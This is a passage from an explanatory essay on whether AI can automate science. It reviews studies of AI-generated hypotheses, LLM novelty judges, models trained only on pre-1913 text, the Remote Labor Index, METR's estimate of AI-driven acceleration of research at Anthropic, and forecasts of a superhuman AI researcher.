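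Hypotheses in the social sciences received the lowest ratings for novelty, feasibility and probability. Bao and colleagues suspect that models struggle in fields where several schools of thought compete, though social scientists may also rate more harshly. Willingness to pursue the ideas was also lowest in the social sciences, but senior researchers accounted for this difference. Junior researchers' willingness did not differ significantly between fields.

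All the participants knew that the hypotheses came from AI, and they did not rate human hypotheses under the same conditions, so the survey can't show whether the models' ideas were better or worse than a colleague's would have been. Researchers understand the puzzle in their own paper better than almost anyone, but they also have a stake in their answer to it.

### Novelty before and after the work

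In 2024, Chenglei Si, Diyi Yang and Tatsunori Hashimoto ran a blind comparison of research ideas from a language model and from human experts. They recruited more than 100 researchers in natural language processing, the branch of computer science that deals with text. According to the summary in *ResearchStudio-Idea* (2026), reviewers rated the model's ideas as more novel than the experts' but less feasible.

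In a follow-up, researchers carried out the ideas and reviewers scored the finished projects. According to *The Novelty Problem*, a blog post about the two studies, scores for the model's ideas fell by 1.05 points on novelty and 1.88 on effectiveness, while scores for the human ideas fell by 0.01 and 0.05. The human ideas then scored higher on many measures. The blogger concludes that the first ratings had measured unfamiliarity. An unfamiliar idea can look original in writing because the reader doesn't yet know why nobody uses it.

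Both studies used models that are now far out of date, so the size of the drop is weak evidence about current ones. But the reason for caution still applies to any study that rates ideas without testing them, including a more recent one in which Xuemei Gu and Mario Krenn combined a language model with a map of concepts from 58 million papers. According to Frontier's *Generating interesting scientific ideas using knowledge graphs and LLMs* (2026), more than 100 research group leaders rated over 4,400 of the resulting ideas and found a quarter interesting. A group leader given 100 such ideas might find 25 interesting but have time to test only one.

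### Can a model judge novelty?

Because experts are slow and expensive, many idea-generating systems use another language model to pick the most novel ideas. Sternlicht, Shahid and colleagues (2026) tested six such judges in *Old Ideas, Novel Problems*, a study led from the Allen Institute for AI and the Hebrew University of Jerusalem. They took submissions to ICLR, a leading machine learning conference, and searched the reviews for comments on originality. The "novel" group contained accepted papers rated in the top tenth of their area whose originality most reviewers praised and none disputed. The less novel group met the opposite criteria. A second test replaced the less novel papers with ideas that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had written in a single pass, given only the name of a research area.

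Small changes to the judge's instructions had large effects. One prompt said that reviewers had found one of two ideas novel and the other not, and asked which was which. Another asked which idea was novel without mentioning reviewers. On pairs of one human idea and one generated idea, switching from the first prompt to the second cut GPT-5.4's accuracy by 52.6 points, to below 50%, and changed its verdict on 55.8% of the pairs. Two different verdicts on the same pair can't both be right, so the judge was inconsistent even if some of the labels are wrong. The scoring counted ties as errors, so an accuracy below 50% doesn't necessarily mean that the judge preferred the less novel idea.

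Some judges did well under some conditions. When judging one idea at a time on the set with generated ideas, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 89 out of 100 on a measure that balances the two kinds of error. GPT-5.2 scored 65. These cases were easy because the ideas came from opposite ends of the scale, whereas most decisions about funding or publication concern ideas nearer the middle.

Giving judges related papers helped less than one might expect, and sometimes made their judgments worse. In one case, a judge without the papers agreed with the reviewers that combining two concepts was novel. After it received papers that described each concept separately, it dismissed the idea as a direct combination of existing ingredients. A judge that reasons this way could also have dismissed the disproof of the unit distance conjecture, because the proof's main tools had all been published already.

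*Language Models Make New Research Sound Old* (Zyskind, 2026) found that newer models can make the right judgment and still give a misleading answer. The test used 40 research questions from papers that a conference had just accepted, with those papers removed from the search results. When GPT-6 Astra had to answer yes or no, it correctly said that 98% of the questions were unstudied. In ordinary answers, it said so plainly for only 8% and usually described related work as having already answered most of the question. A model that always answered "unstudied" would have scored 100% on these questions, but the six models tested were also 89% to 99% accurate on sets that mixed studied and unstudied questions.

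The closest earlier paper caused much of the hedging. When Zyskind replaced it with one that shared only the topic, the share of hedged answers across the six models fell from 61% to 33%. A fixed template that stated the model's yes-or-no judgment first, and then what the closest paper left unanswered, raised Astra's plain answers from 8% to 95%. Hedging is therefore much easier to fix than unstable judgment.

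Judging which idea is better is harder than checking whether anyone has studied it. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked models to choose between proposals for AI safety research. Claude Fable 5 agreed with experienced researchers on 60% of 92 pairs, compared with an estimated 77% for another human researcher. With so few pairs, the margin of error is about 10 points, so the model may have done barely better than chance.

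Wording may also influence judges. In *Are explicit novelty claims in research abstracts associated with higher ChatGPT scores?*, Kousha and Thelwall (2026) found that among 99,245 journal articles, ChatGPT gave higher quality scores to those whose abstracts claimed novelty. Some of those articles may really have been more novel.

In the survey by Bao and colleagues, ratings from general-purpose models correlated only weakly with the scientists' ratings, never above 0.35 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. These models also rated model-generated hypotheses as more novel than the authors' hypotheses. The team then trained a 14-billion-parameter model on the scientists' preferences. In 69% of new pairs of biology hypotheses, it picked the one that a scientist had rated as more novel. By comparison, two conference reviewers agree about which of two papers is better around 61% of the time.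 A model can evidently learn much of experts' taste from examples, including any flaws in that taste.

### Anticipating the papers of 2025

Checking proposed ideas against later research avoids relying on anyone's opinion of them. Uzunoglu and colleagues did this by testing models on materials that entered a database after the models' cut-off dates. *The Alien Space of Science* (Artiles, Weiss and colleagues, 2026) applied the approach to research methods, using 16,068 papers about language models.

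They first had a language model break each paper into short descriptions of its methods, and grouped similar descriptions into "idea atoms". An atom might be the trick of having a small model draft text for a larger one to check. Two small networks then scored combinations of atoms. One estimated coherence, or how plausibly the atoms could appear in the same paper. The other estimated availability, or how close a combination was to what existing groups of authors had worked on. The final score was

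(1 − β) × coherence + β × unavailability,

with both quantities put on a common scale. Raising β favours combinations that researchers in the field are less likely to think of.

To test prediction, the team built the atoms and both networks from papers published before 2025. This gave 191 atoms, which form 1,143,135 possible sets of three. Papers from 2025 contained 2,424 of these sets. The team took the 10,000 highest-scoring sets, under 1% of the total, and counted how many were among the 2,424. They also counted the strictly novel ones, whose three atoms had never appeared together in an earlier paper in the collection.

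| Weight on unavailability (β) | 2025 combinations found | Strictly novel ones |
|---|---|---|
| Expected from random choice | 21 | 12 |
| 0 | 762 | 29 |
| 0.4 | 453 | 40 |
| 0.6 | 31 | 16 |

The first setting found 35.9 times as many combinations as chance. But 733 of its 762 hits were combinations that had already appeared before 2025, so most of its hits were predictions that researchers would keep combining the same things. For strictly novel combinations, the best result in the table was 3.24 times chance. Its list of 10,000 suggestions included 40 of the 1,411 novel combinations that appeared, or one for every 250 suggestions.

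This is still evidence that older papers contain some information about which new combinations will follow. But it is only indirect evidence about language models, because the small networks did the ranking without them. A set of three atoms is also much less specific than a research idea, since two papers could use the same three methods to answer different questions and count as the same hit.

Artiles and colleagues also compared the system with ordinary prompting. When they asked Claude Opus 4.7 for 300 combinations in separate conversations, the results were as varied as 57 completely different ideas. When it produced all 300 in one conversation and could see its earlier choices, the figure rose to 198, compared with 225 for the new system. Much of the repetition therefore came from asking in separate conversations.

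Ten human raters scored ten ideas from each method, and the same Claude model wrote up all of the ideas. Those from the new system and those from Claude's separate conversations both averaged 4.03 for quality, while random combinations averaged 3.75. The sample is small, but the narrow gap suggests that a good write-up can make almost any combination look like a reasonable project.

### Finding the right inspiration

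In *ResearchBench*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested language models directly on one step in forming a hypothesis. They assume that most hypotheses combine a research question with one or more pieces of outside knowledge. For example, the method used to train neural networks combines the problem of adjusting many layers with the chain rule from calculus.

An automated system extracted the research question and the earlier papers that had inspired the answer from each of 1,386 papers published in 2024 across 12 disciplines. A model then received the question and 75 candidate papers, of which two or three were real inspirations. About 25 of the others were close to the original paper's topic, 25 came from the same discipline and 25 came from other disciplines. The model narrowed the candidates to 15 and then to 3. GPT-4o's list of 15 included 83% of the real inspirations, and its list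 of 3 included 46%, compared with 4% for random choice.

Random choice among all the papers is too low a baseline, because models almost never kept papers from other disciplines. If the real inspirations all looked close to the topic, a model could reject every other paper, guess among the remaining 27 or 28, and still keep about 11% of the inspirations. GPT-4o did much better than that, so it was using more than the topic.

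Liu and colleagues describe the task as out-of-distribution because nobody should have connected the inspiration to the question before. That holds only if no earlier paper hinted at the connection, which is hard to check. The model also chose from 75 papers that were guaranteed to include the answer, whereas a scientist has to search millions, often without knowing that a useful paper exists.

A newer benchmark, *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026), doesn't give models a list of candidates. Six models received literature with a 2025 cutoff and wrote more than 90,000 proposals, which were compared with what researchers published in 2026. The models matched the broad directions their fields took, but did far worse on the specific approaches. This fits the combination study, where continuing trends were much easier to predict than new steps.

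Any such test gives higher scores to ideas that resemble what people did next, so it counts an excellent proposal that everyone overlooked as a failure and a fashionable but fruitless one as a success.

### The relativity test

Models could be tested on a past discovery whose value is no longer in doubt. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed training an AI system only on knowledge available up to 1911 and seeing whether it could arrive at general relativity, as Albert Einstein did in 1915. According to The Asia Business Daily's *DeepMind CEO*, Hassabis would consider a system that succeeded to be artificial general intelligence. *The Einstein Test* (Benrimoh, Harel and colleagues, 2026) proposes the same kind of test for known scientific breakthroughs in general.

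A correct answer would be easy to recognise. Astronomers knew long before 1911 that Newton's theory leaves a small part of the drift in Mercury's orbit unexplained, about 43 seconds of arc per century. General relativity accounts for this remainder without any adjustment. It also predicts that starlight passing the sun bends twice as much as Einstein calculated in 1911.

That earlier calculation shows how much the choice of cut-off date matters. By 1911 Einstein had published special relativity and the principle that gravity and acceleration are locally indistinguishable, and mathematicians had worked out the geometry that general relativity needed. A model with all this in its training data would have to take only the last steps, though these were still very hard. A model with a 1904 cut-off would also have to come up with special relativity and the principle about gravity and acceleration.

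The wording of the question matters too. Asking a model whether gravity might be the curvature of space and time gives away the central idea. In Gowers's terms, it supplies most of the hints whose absence made the problem difficult. A fair test would give the model the puzzles physicists recognised in 1911 and leave it to identify which were connected.

In *LLMs can't jump*, Zahavy (2026), a researcher at Google DeepMind, expects current methods to fail. He argues that language models are good at finding patterns and increasingly good at deduction, but have no mechanism for inventing a new explanation. His main example is general relativity. Einstein had very little data that called for the theory, so a system that looked only for the shortest description of the data would have had little reason to find it. The argument identifies what the test should measure, but only a capable model whose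 training data has a clean historical cut-off could show whether Zahavy is right.

### Models trained on old text

No such model exists yet. In an experiment called Machina Mirabilis, Michael Hla trained a model with 3.3 billion parameters on about 22 billion tokens of pre-1900 text to see whether it could arrive at quantum mechanics. *Can an LLM Trained Only on Pre-1900 Text Rediscover Modern Physics?* notes that the model is small by current standards. *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?* (2025) reports that a model with 774 million parameters, trained on books published between 1880 and 1914, reproduced the style of the period well but wrote less coherently than GPT-4o.

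Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, trained a larger model, TypewriterLM, and compared it with others, including Hla's GPT-1900. The table shows the percentage of questions each model answered correctly on school science (where guessing would score about 25%) and on historical events from before its cut-off.

| Model | Parameters | Cut-off | Easier science | Harder science | Earlier events |
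|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1900 | 3.3 billion | 1900 | 36.7 | 23.9 | 5.6 |
| TypewriterLM | 7.2 billion | 1913 | 43.3 | 27.9 | 6.2 |
| Talkie-1930 | 13 billion | 1930 | 55.8 | 35.6 | 34.5 |
| Qwen3-4B, a modern model | 4 billion | 2025 | 77.4 | 51.6 | – |

A model that barely beats guessing on school science has no realistic chance of finding general relativity, so its failure wouldn't show what language models can or can't do in principle. Some of the weakness comes from the tests' modern wording. When Luo and colleagues rewrote a test of everyday reasoning in the prose of the 1800s, TypewriterLM's score rose from 36% to 40%, while Qwen3-4B's fell from 66% to 54%.

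The main problem is the shortage of text. TypewriterLM was trained on 54 billion tokens, less than a hundredth of Olmo 3's pretraining data. Scientific papers from the Royal Society made up only 0.13% of TypewriterLM's training text, although some of the books in it cover science. The text is also entirely in English, but Einstein's papers of 1905 and 1911 appeared in German, so the model was probably never trained on the work it would have to build on.

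The opposite danger is leakage, in which later text gets into the training data. TypewriterLM had learned about the founding of Czechoslovakia in 1918 and the US Civil Rights Act of 1964. Luo and colleagues traced both to publications that started before 1913 but continued for decades, because library catalogues sometimes date a whole series by its first year. Talkie-1930 could name the US president of 1936. Such leaks were rare, and TypewriterLM recalled at most 0.6% of later events. But even rare leaks could matter here, because scientific journals are also long-running series, and a single misdated volume could contain an explanation of relativity.

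Modern knowledge can also enter after pretraining. GPT-1900 learned to follow instructions from answers that a modern language model had written freely, so a hint of modern physics in its replies could come from those answers. Luo's team allowed only words from the historical source text in TypewriterLM's example answers, apart from a short list of function words. This restriction is much safer, but it limits what the model can learn about reasoning.

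Reinforcement learning might make up for part of the shortage. Researchers could train a historical model on problems from old mathematics and physics textbooks and use a program to mark its answers. This would strengthen the model's reasoning without adding modern text. They would have to choose the problems without relativity in mind, and the model would already have to be able to solve some of them.

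## Does success on checkable problems show that research can be automated?

Success in mathematics does not show that models can automate research in general, because much research can't be checked quickly. The largest models have also improved at work that people have to judge, but outsiders can't tell whether this comes from transfer or from training on more kinds of work. AI research may be an exception, because enough of it is checkable that models could take over a large part even if transfer is weak.

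### The argument in five steps

The mathematician Kit Yates, in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), writes that AI has overtaken humans in "arguably the most difficult of human mental endeavours". It is tempting to conclude that the rest of science will follow. Set out in full, the argument runs like this:

1. Models have solved open problems in mathematics that had defeated experts.
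2. They owe this largely to training on tasks that a program can mark.
3. The skills they gained there carry over to choosing problems, designing experiments and judging results, which no program can mark. This step rests on transfer.
4. Together with what models can already do, such as searching the literature and writing code, these skills cover everything a research project needs.
5. Research can therefore be automated.

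The first step is true, and the second is likely. The fourth leaves out laboratory experiments, which take time and need someone to run them.

The third step is the most doubtful. Yates ranks tasks by how hard people find them, and the order may be different for models. Four days after the Riemann proof was announced, Williams wrote that models might be able to solve the hardest mathematical problems and still struggle to plan a wedding. The ability behind the proof might not extend far beyond abstract subjects such as mathematics and programming.

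Programs cannot check every part of mathematical research. A February article from Harvard (2026) divides this research into asking a good question, developing a framework for attacking it, and solving it. It treats the first two as beyond AI's abilities and describes a challenge for AI systems that tested only the third. The later proofs cast doubt on part of that judgment, because Claude helped build the framework for the Riemann proof when it proposed that the chain should grow with √*x*. But people still posed all the questions.

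### What the largest models can do

The leading proofs of 2026 came from general-purpose models rather than programs built only to prove theorems. An internal version of Astra generated OpenAI's ten August results, and the released GPT-6 Astra worked out the rules of unfamiliar games. In the small-model experiments, RL on one subject mostly brought out abilities the models already had from pretraining. Frontier models learn far more in pretraining, so the same kind of RL could have wider effects on them.

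The Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, covers a broader range of work. AI agents attempt real projects that clients paid freelancers to do, and the score is the share of results judged at least as good as the freelancer's. The best agent scored 2.5% at launch. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2.

Most freelance projects have no answer key, so this is good evidence that progress has not been confined to checkable tasks. Still, nearly six in ten projects fell short. GPT-6 Astra scored only about 21%, according to Anthropic's figures, although its best score on the ARC-AGI-3 games was near-perfect. The client also decides what to make before the agent starts, so the index does not measure how well a model chooses a problem.

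Transfer may also explain little of the rise. AI companies do not publish their full training data, and they can buy practice tasks for many kinds of work. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers the AI industry, counts more than 35 companies selling such tasks. Some hire developers to copy websites such as DoorDash and Uber Eats so that AI agents can practise on the copies.

Suppose one model improves at 50 kinds of work after training on all 50, and another improves at the same 50 after training on only five. Their scores could be identical, but only the second model shows transfer. The difference matters for science because somebody has to think of a practice task before a model can train on it. Developers can think of tasks for booking a delivery or building a spreadsheet, but it is much harder to think of one for a kind of experiment that nobody has invented.

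METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, recently tested judgment more directly. It is best known for measuring the length of tasks that models can complete, based on how long the same tasks take people. On its original chart, this length doubled every four months. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR has now added longer and more open-ended tasks. In one, models designed new tests of AI systems, and METR's staff found none of the designs useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

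These results suggest that judgment lags behind programming, but two tasks are a small sample. The first result would also be easier to interpret if compared with the share of human designs that METR's staff find useful. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports evaluations of public models, and the companies that develop them have stronger ones.

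Such limits can also disappear quickly. In *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof*, the neuroscientist Tony Zador recalls that in October 2026 Terence Tao said the Riemann hypothesis was still out of reach for AI. Tao guessed that people and AI together might make further progress around 2050, but the proof came five weeks after he spoke.

### Sutskever's two students

Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs Safe Superintelligence, gave a well-known version of the sceptical case in November 2025. In *Ilya Sutskever*, an interview by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he said that models "generalize dramatically worse than people". He was puzzled that they did so well on hard tests yet made elementary mistakes. For example, a model asked to fix a bug might introduce a second one, then bring back the first when asked to fix the second.

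One of Sutskever's explanations is that companies take inspiration from published tests when they choose training tasks for RL, perhaps without meaning to. Pretraining uses all the available text, but somebody has to decide what goes into RL, and companies want a new model to do well on the tests. If the resulting skills also transfer poorly, test scores will rise faster than usefulness.

Sutskever described two students of competitive programming. One practises for 10,000 hours, solves every available problem and becomes one of the best. The other practises for 100 hours and also does very well. He and Patel agreed that the second would probably have the better career. Sutskever compared models to the first student, but with even more practice, because developers collect every problem they can find and then generate variations.

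Sutskever accepts that evolution gave people a head start in sight and movement, but not in mathematics and programming, which are too recent for evolution to have prepared us for them. He concludes that people have a better way of learning. Part of it may be a reliable sense of how well they are doing. A teenager learning to drive notices mistakes at once, without an examiner scoring each turn. Similarly, a scientist may sense that a project won't work long before it fails.

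The mathematical results of 2026 are consistent with this argument, because the first student could also prove great theorems after enough practice. Research judgment is harder to practice. It can take a year or more to find out whether a research direction was a good one, and this slow feedback limits the number of attempts, as it does with laboratory experiments. Sutskever's view therefore predicts fast progress in mathematics and programming and slower progress in research judgment, which is roughly what METR found.

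His view explains the Remote Labor Index results less well, unless the companies trained on a lot of similar work. It also allows for models to improve. Sutskever thinks a model could learn to judge its own progress partway through a task, and that this would make RL more efficient.

### Patel's argument from what companies do

In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Dwarkesh Patel pointed out that AI companies were paying to train models to use a web browser or build a financial model in Excel. He argued that this training would be pointless if models could soon learn on the job as people do, and that AI with human-like abilities was not close if they couldn't. He took the spending as a sign that the companies themselves expected models to keep generalising poorly.

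In one of Patel's examples, a biologist told him at a dinner that her work included looking at slides and deciding whether a dot was a macrophage, a type of immune cell, or only looked like one. An AI researcher there replied that it would be easy to train a model to do that. Patel thought this missed the point, because it would not be worthwhile to build one training process for the way her laboratory prepares its slides and then another for the next small task. He argued that people are valuable because they learn hundreds of such things without special training.

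Patel considers the objection that teaching a skill once is more efficient than having every copy of a model relearn it for each customer. He accepts this for common tools such as browsers, but says most jobs depend heavily on skills specific to one company or situation.

Another reply is that customers pay for a model that is reliable with spreadsheets today, so a company has a reason to train it on spreadsheets even if transfer would eventually have produced much of the same skill. Spending on this training is good evidence that transfer had not yet made the model reliable enough to sell, but weaker evidence that little skill transferred.

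According to Newsroom America, the computer scientist Sayash Kapoor told MIT Technology Review in November 2026 that it was no surprise that models fall short on open-ended tasks. He also said that a fuller understanding needs much more work. Williams concluded that nobody knows whether the Riemann proof is a sign that AI itself will progress faster.

### AI research is partly checkable

Progress in AI could speed up without wide transfer, because AI researchers can measure many of their results. To test an idea for training, they can train two small models, one with the new method and one without, and compare the scores. They can also time a program that makes chips run faster. Models can practise such tasks directly, so for this part of research the third step of the argument isn't needed.

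In December 2025 Patel thought this route very implausible, because an automated researcher would have to discover a way of learning that people had sought for most of a century, while lacking learning abilities that children have. The objection looks weaker now that Claude has helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis. However, no single test can recognise a better way of learning in the way that a proof checker can confirm that a proof is finished. Researchers can measure parts of it, such as how many examples a model needs to reach a given score.

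The best evidence that AI is already speeding up AI research comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). As Lorica (2026) describes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, a small METR team spent 11 weeks on the study. The team interviewed about 15 employees and reviewed staff surveys, records of staffing and training compute, and test results for released and unreleased models. It estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance.

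The estimate is uncertain. Lorica notes that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, depending on how one analyses the tests, and falls to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. METR says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the team found most informative, and that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. The measure is also based mostly on tasks with clear answers, so it provides little evidence of whether models are improving at judgment.

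### How much faster are the researchers?

The estimate may still be indirect evidence about judgment, depending on how much faster Anthropic's researchers must be working to account for it. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the study, estimates that speedup in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026).

AI improves through more training compute and through better methods, which get more out of the same compute. If each used to supply half of the progress, and total progress doubles while compute grows as before, then compute still supplies 0.5 and better methods must supply 1.5, three times as much as they did. Cotra uses a range of two to three times to allow for uncertainty.

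Finding better methods takes both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, and computing power follows its previous trend, the speed of progress rises with the square root of labour. Making progress two to three times faster then takes four to nine times as much labour. Good ideas also become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so Cotra's final estimate is about ten times as much labour. Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about 12 times.

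A tenfold speed-up, in Cotra's sense, means that researchers get ten days of work done in one. This is possible only if tasks that AI does not speed up at all took up at most a tenth of their working time before. It would be hard to reach that speed-up with help on programming alone, unless programming and similar tasks had taken up nearly all of their time. A tenfold speed-up would therefore suggest that models already help with some of the judgment.

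Karthik Tadepalli, in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (2026), argues that computing power for experiments probably did not stay on its old path. A company whose researchers work faster has a strong reason to give them more computing power, since otherwise they can't test their ideas. Tadepalli uses a formula in which

progress in methods is proportional to labour^0.55 × experiment compute^0.45.

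Doubling progress requires about 3.5 times as much labour if experiment compute stays fixed, but only twice as much if experiment compute also doubles. Tadepalli concludes that AI accounts for less than half of the acceleration. METR was confident that training compute did not explain the acceleration, but training compute is different from the compute used for experiments.

If Tadepalli is right, the researchers' speed-up could be as low as two or three times. Between a third and a half of their work could then still proceed at the old speed, which is compatible with models that are good at programming and poor at judgment. Tadepalli argues from what Anthropic had reason to do, so figures for the company's experiment compute would help decide between the two estimates.

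### Forecasts of automated AI research

METR's estimate has had a large effect on forecasts. Five days later, the AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario "AI 2027", published *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), which forecasts when a "superhuman AI researcher" will exist. The term means, roughly, AI good enough that a company would rather rely on it alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. Before the update, even the most bullish of the forecasters gave only a 50% chance of this before 2029. Now they all think it will likely happen in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow progress.

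They used several methods:

| Method | Forecast for a superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Continue the recent improvement in research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Continue the growth in the speed-up that staff report | Mid-2028 |
| Continue the rise in the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI does | Late 2027 |
| Continue the growth in speed-up per point of a capability index | July or December 2027 |
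| Use the group's full model, keeping only runs that match METR's estimate | February 2027 |

The dates are close together, but the methods are not independent, because most of them rely on METR's study or on figures from Anthropic. Lifland and colleagues say METR's study influenced them more than any other source. They infer from it that AI has made progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. This is consistent with attributing 80% of a doubling of the pace to AI, since 2^0.8 is about 1.74. If the true acceleration were 1.4 and AI accounted for half of it, the same calculation would give about 1.2.

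In the most bullish version of their earlier model, a speed-up as large as 1.7 by November had less than a 4% chance, so the runs they kept, which all reached it, were unusual. In the typical run they kept, AI already matched the median researcher in September 2026 at research taste, the ability to pick experiments worth running. That is an assumption needed to fit METR's estimate rather than a measurement, and it is hard to reconcile with METR's finding that models designed no useful evaluations. The earliest date in the table therefore depends on the skill with the weakest evidence.

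A model could develop research taste through direct practice instead of transfer. An AI company runs a great many experiments, and the model could predict which would succeed and then learn from the results. Most sciences have fewer and slower experiments to learn from. Even in AI, a method that helps a small model may fail in a large one, and a company can afford only a few full-size training runs.

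Transfer matters more for the second forecast by Lifland and colleagues, who give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. If transfer is weak, an automated AI researcher would not reach that level itself. It would have to build training tasks for one profession after another, or invent a system that learns as efficiently as people do. A year earlier, Patel had expected human-level learning on the job to take another five to ten years. Much of the difference between the two forecasts depends on whether an automated researcher can invent such a system without already being able to learn that efficiently itself.

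### Five questions for a discovery claim

A claimed discovery can be entirely sound and still show nothing about the third step of the argument. It helps to establish first what the system did. Here are five questions, with answers for the Riemann proof:

1. Was the answer already in the literature? No published proof existed, and specialists would have known of one. Williams reports that Alessandro Maria Masullo had shared the rival draft, written without AI, with other mathematicians months earlier, but it was not yet public.

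2. What did people contribute? Alpöge guided the search and credits Claude with a crucial suggestion, which outsiders can't check without the prompts. The same difficulty arose with First Proof, a challenge that set research problems for AI systems. In Scientific American's *Is AI solving proofs—or just dividing our opinions?*, the journalist Joseph Howlett says that outsiders could not tell how far the companies had consulted mathematicians.

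3. How many attempts failed? The published code gives no success rate. However, nobody can dismiss the result as a lucky pick from a long list of obscure problems, because people had named this one in advance as a test for AI. Superforecasters had put the chance of AI or anyone else solving another Millennium problem by the end of the year at only 10%, according to Williams.

4. What checked the answer? Several independent programs accepted the proof. Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes a joint statement of "full confidence" from two organisations that develop Lean and its mathematical library.

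5. Why is it important? Hundreds of papers and books explore what would follow if the hypothesis were true, and the proof removes that condition. Its value as a source of new ideas is less certain. Zador reports that, as far as mathematicians can yet tell, it needed no new kind of mathematics.
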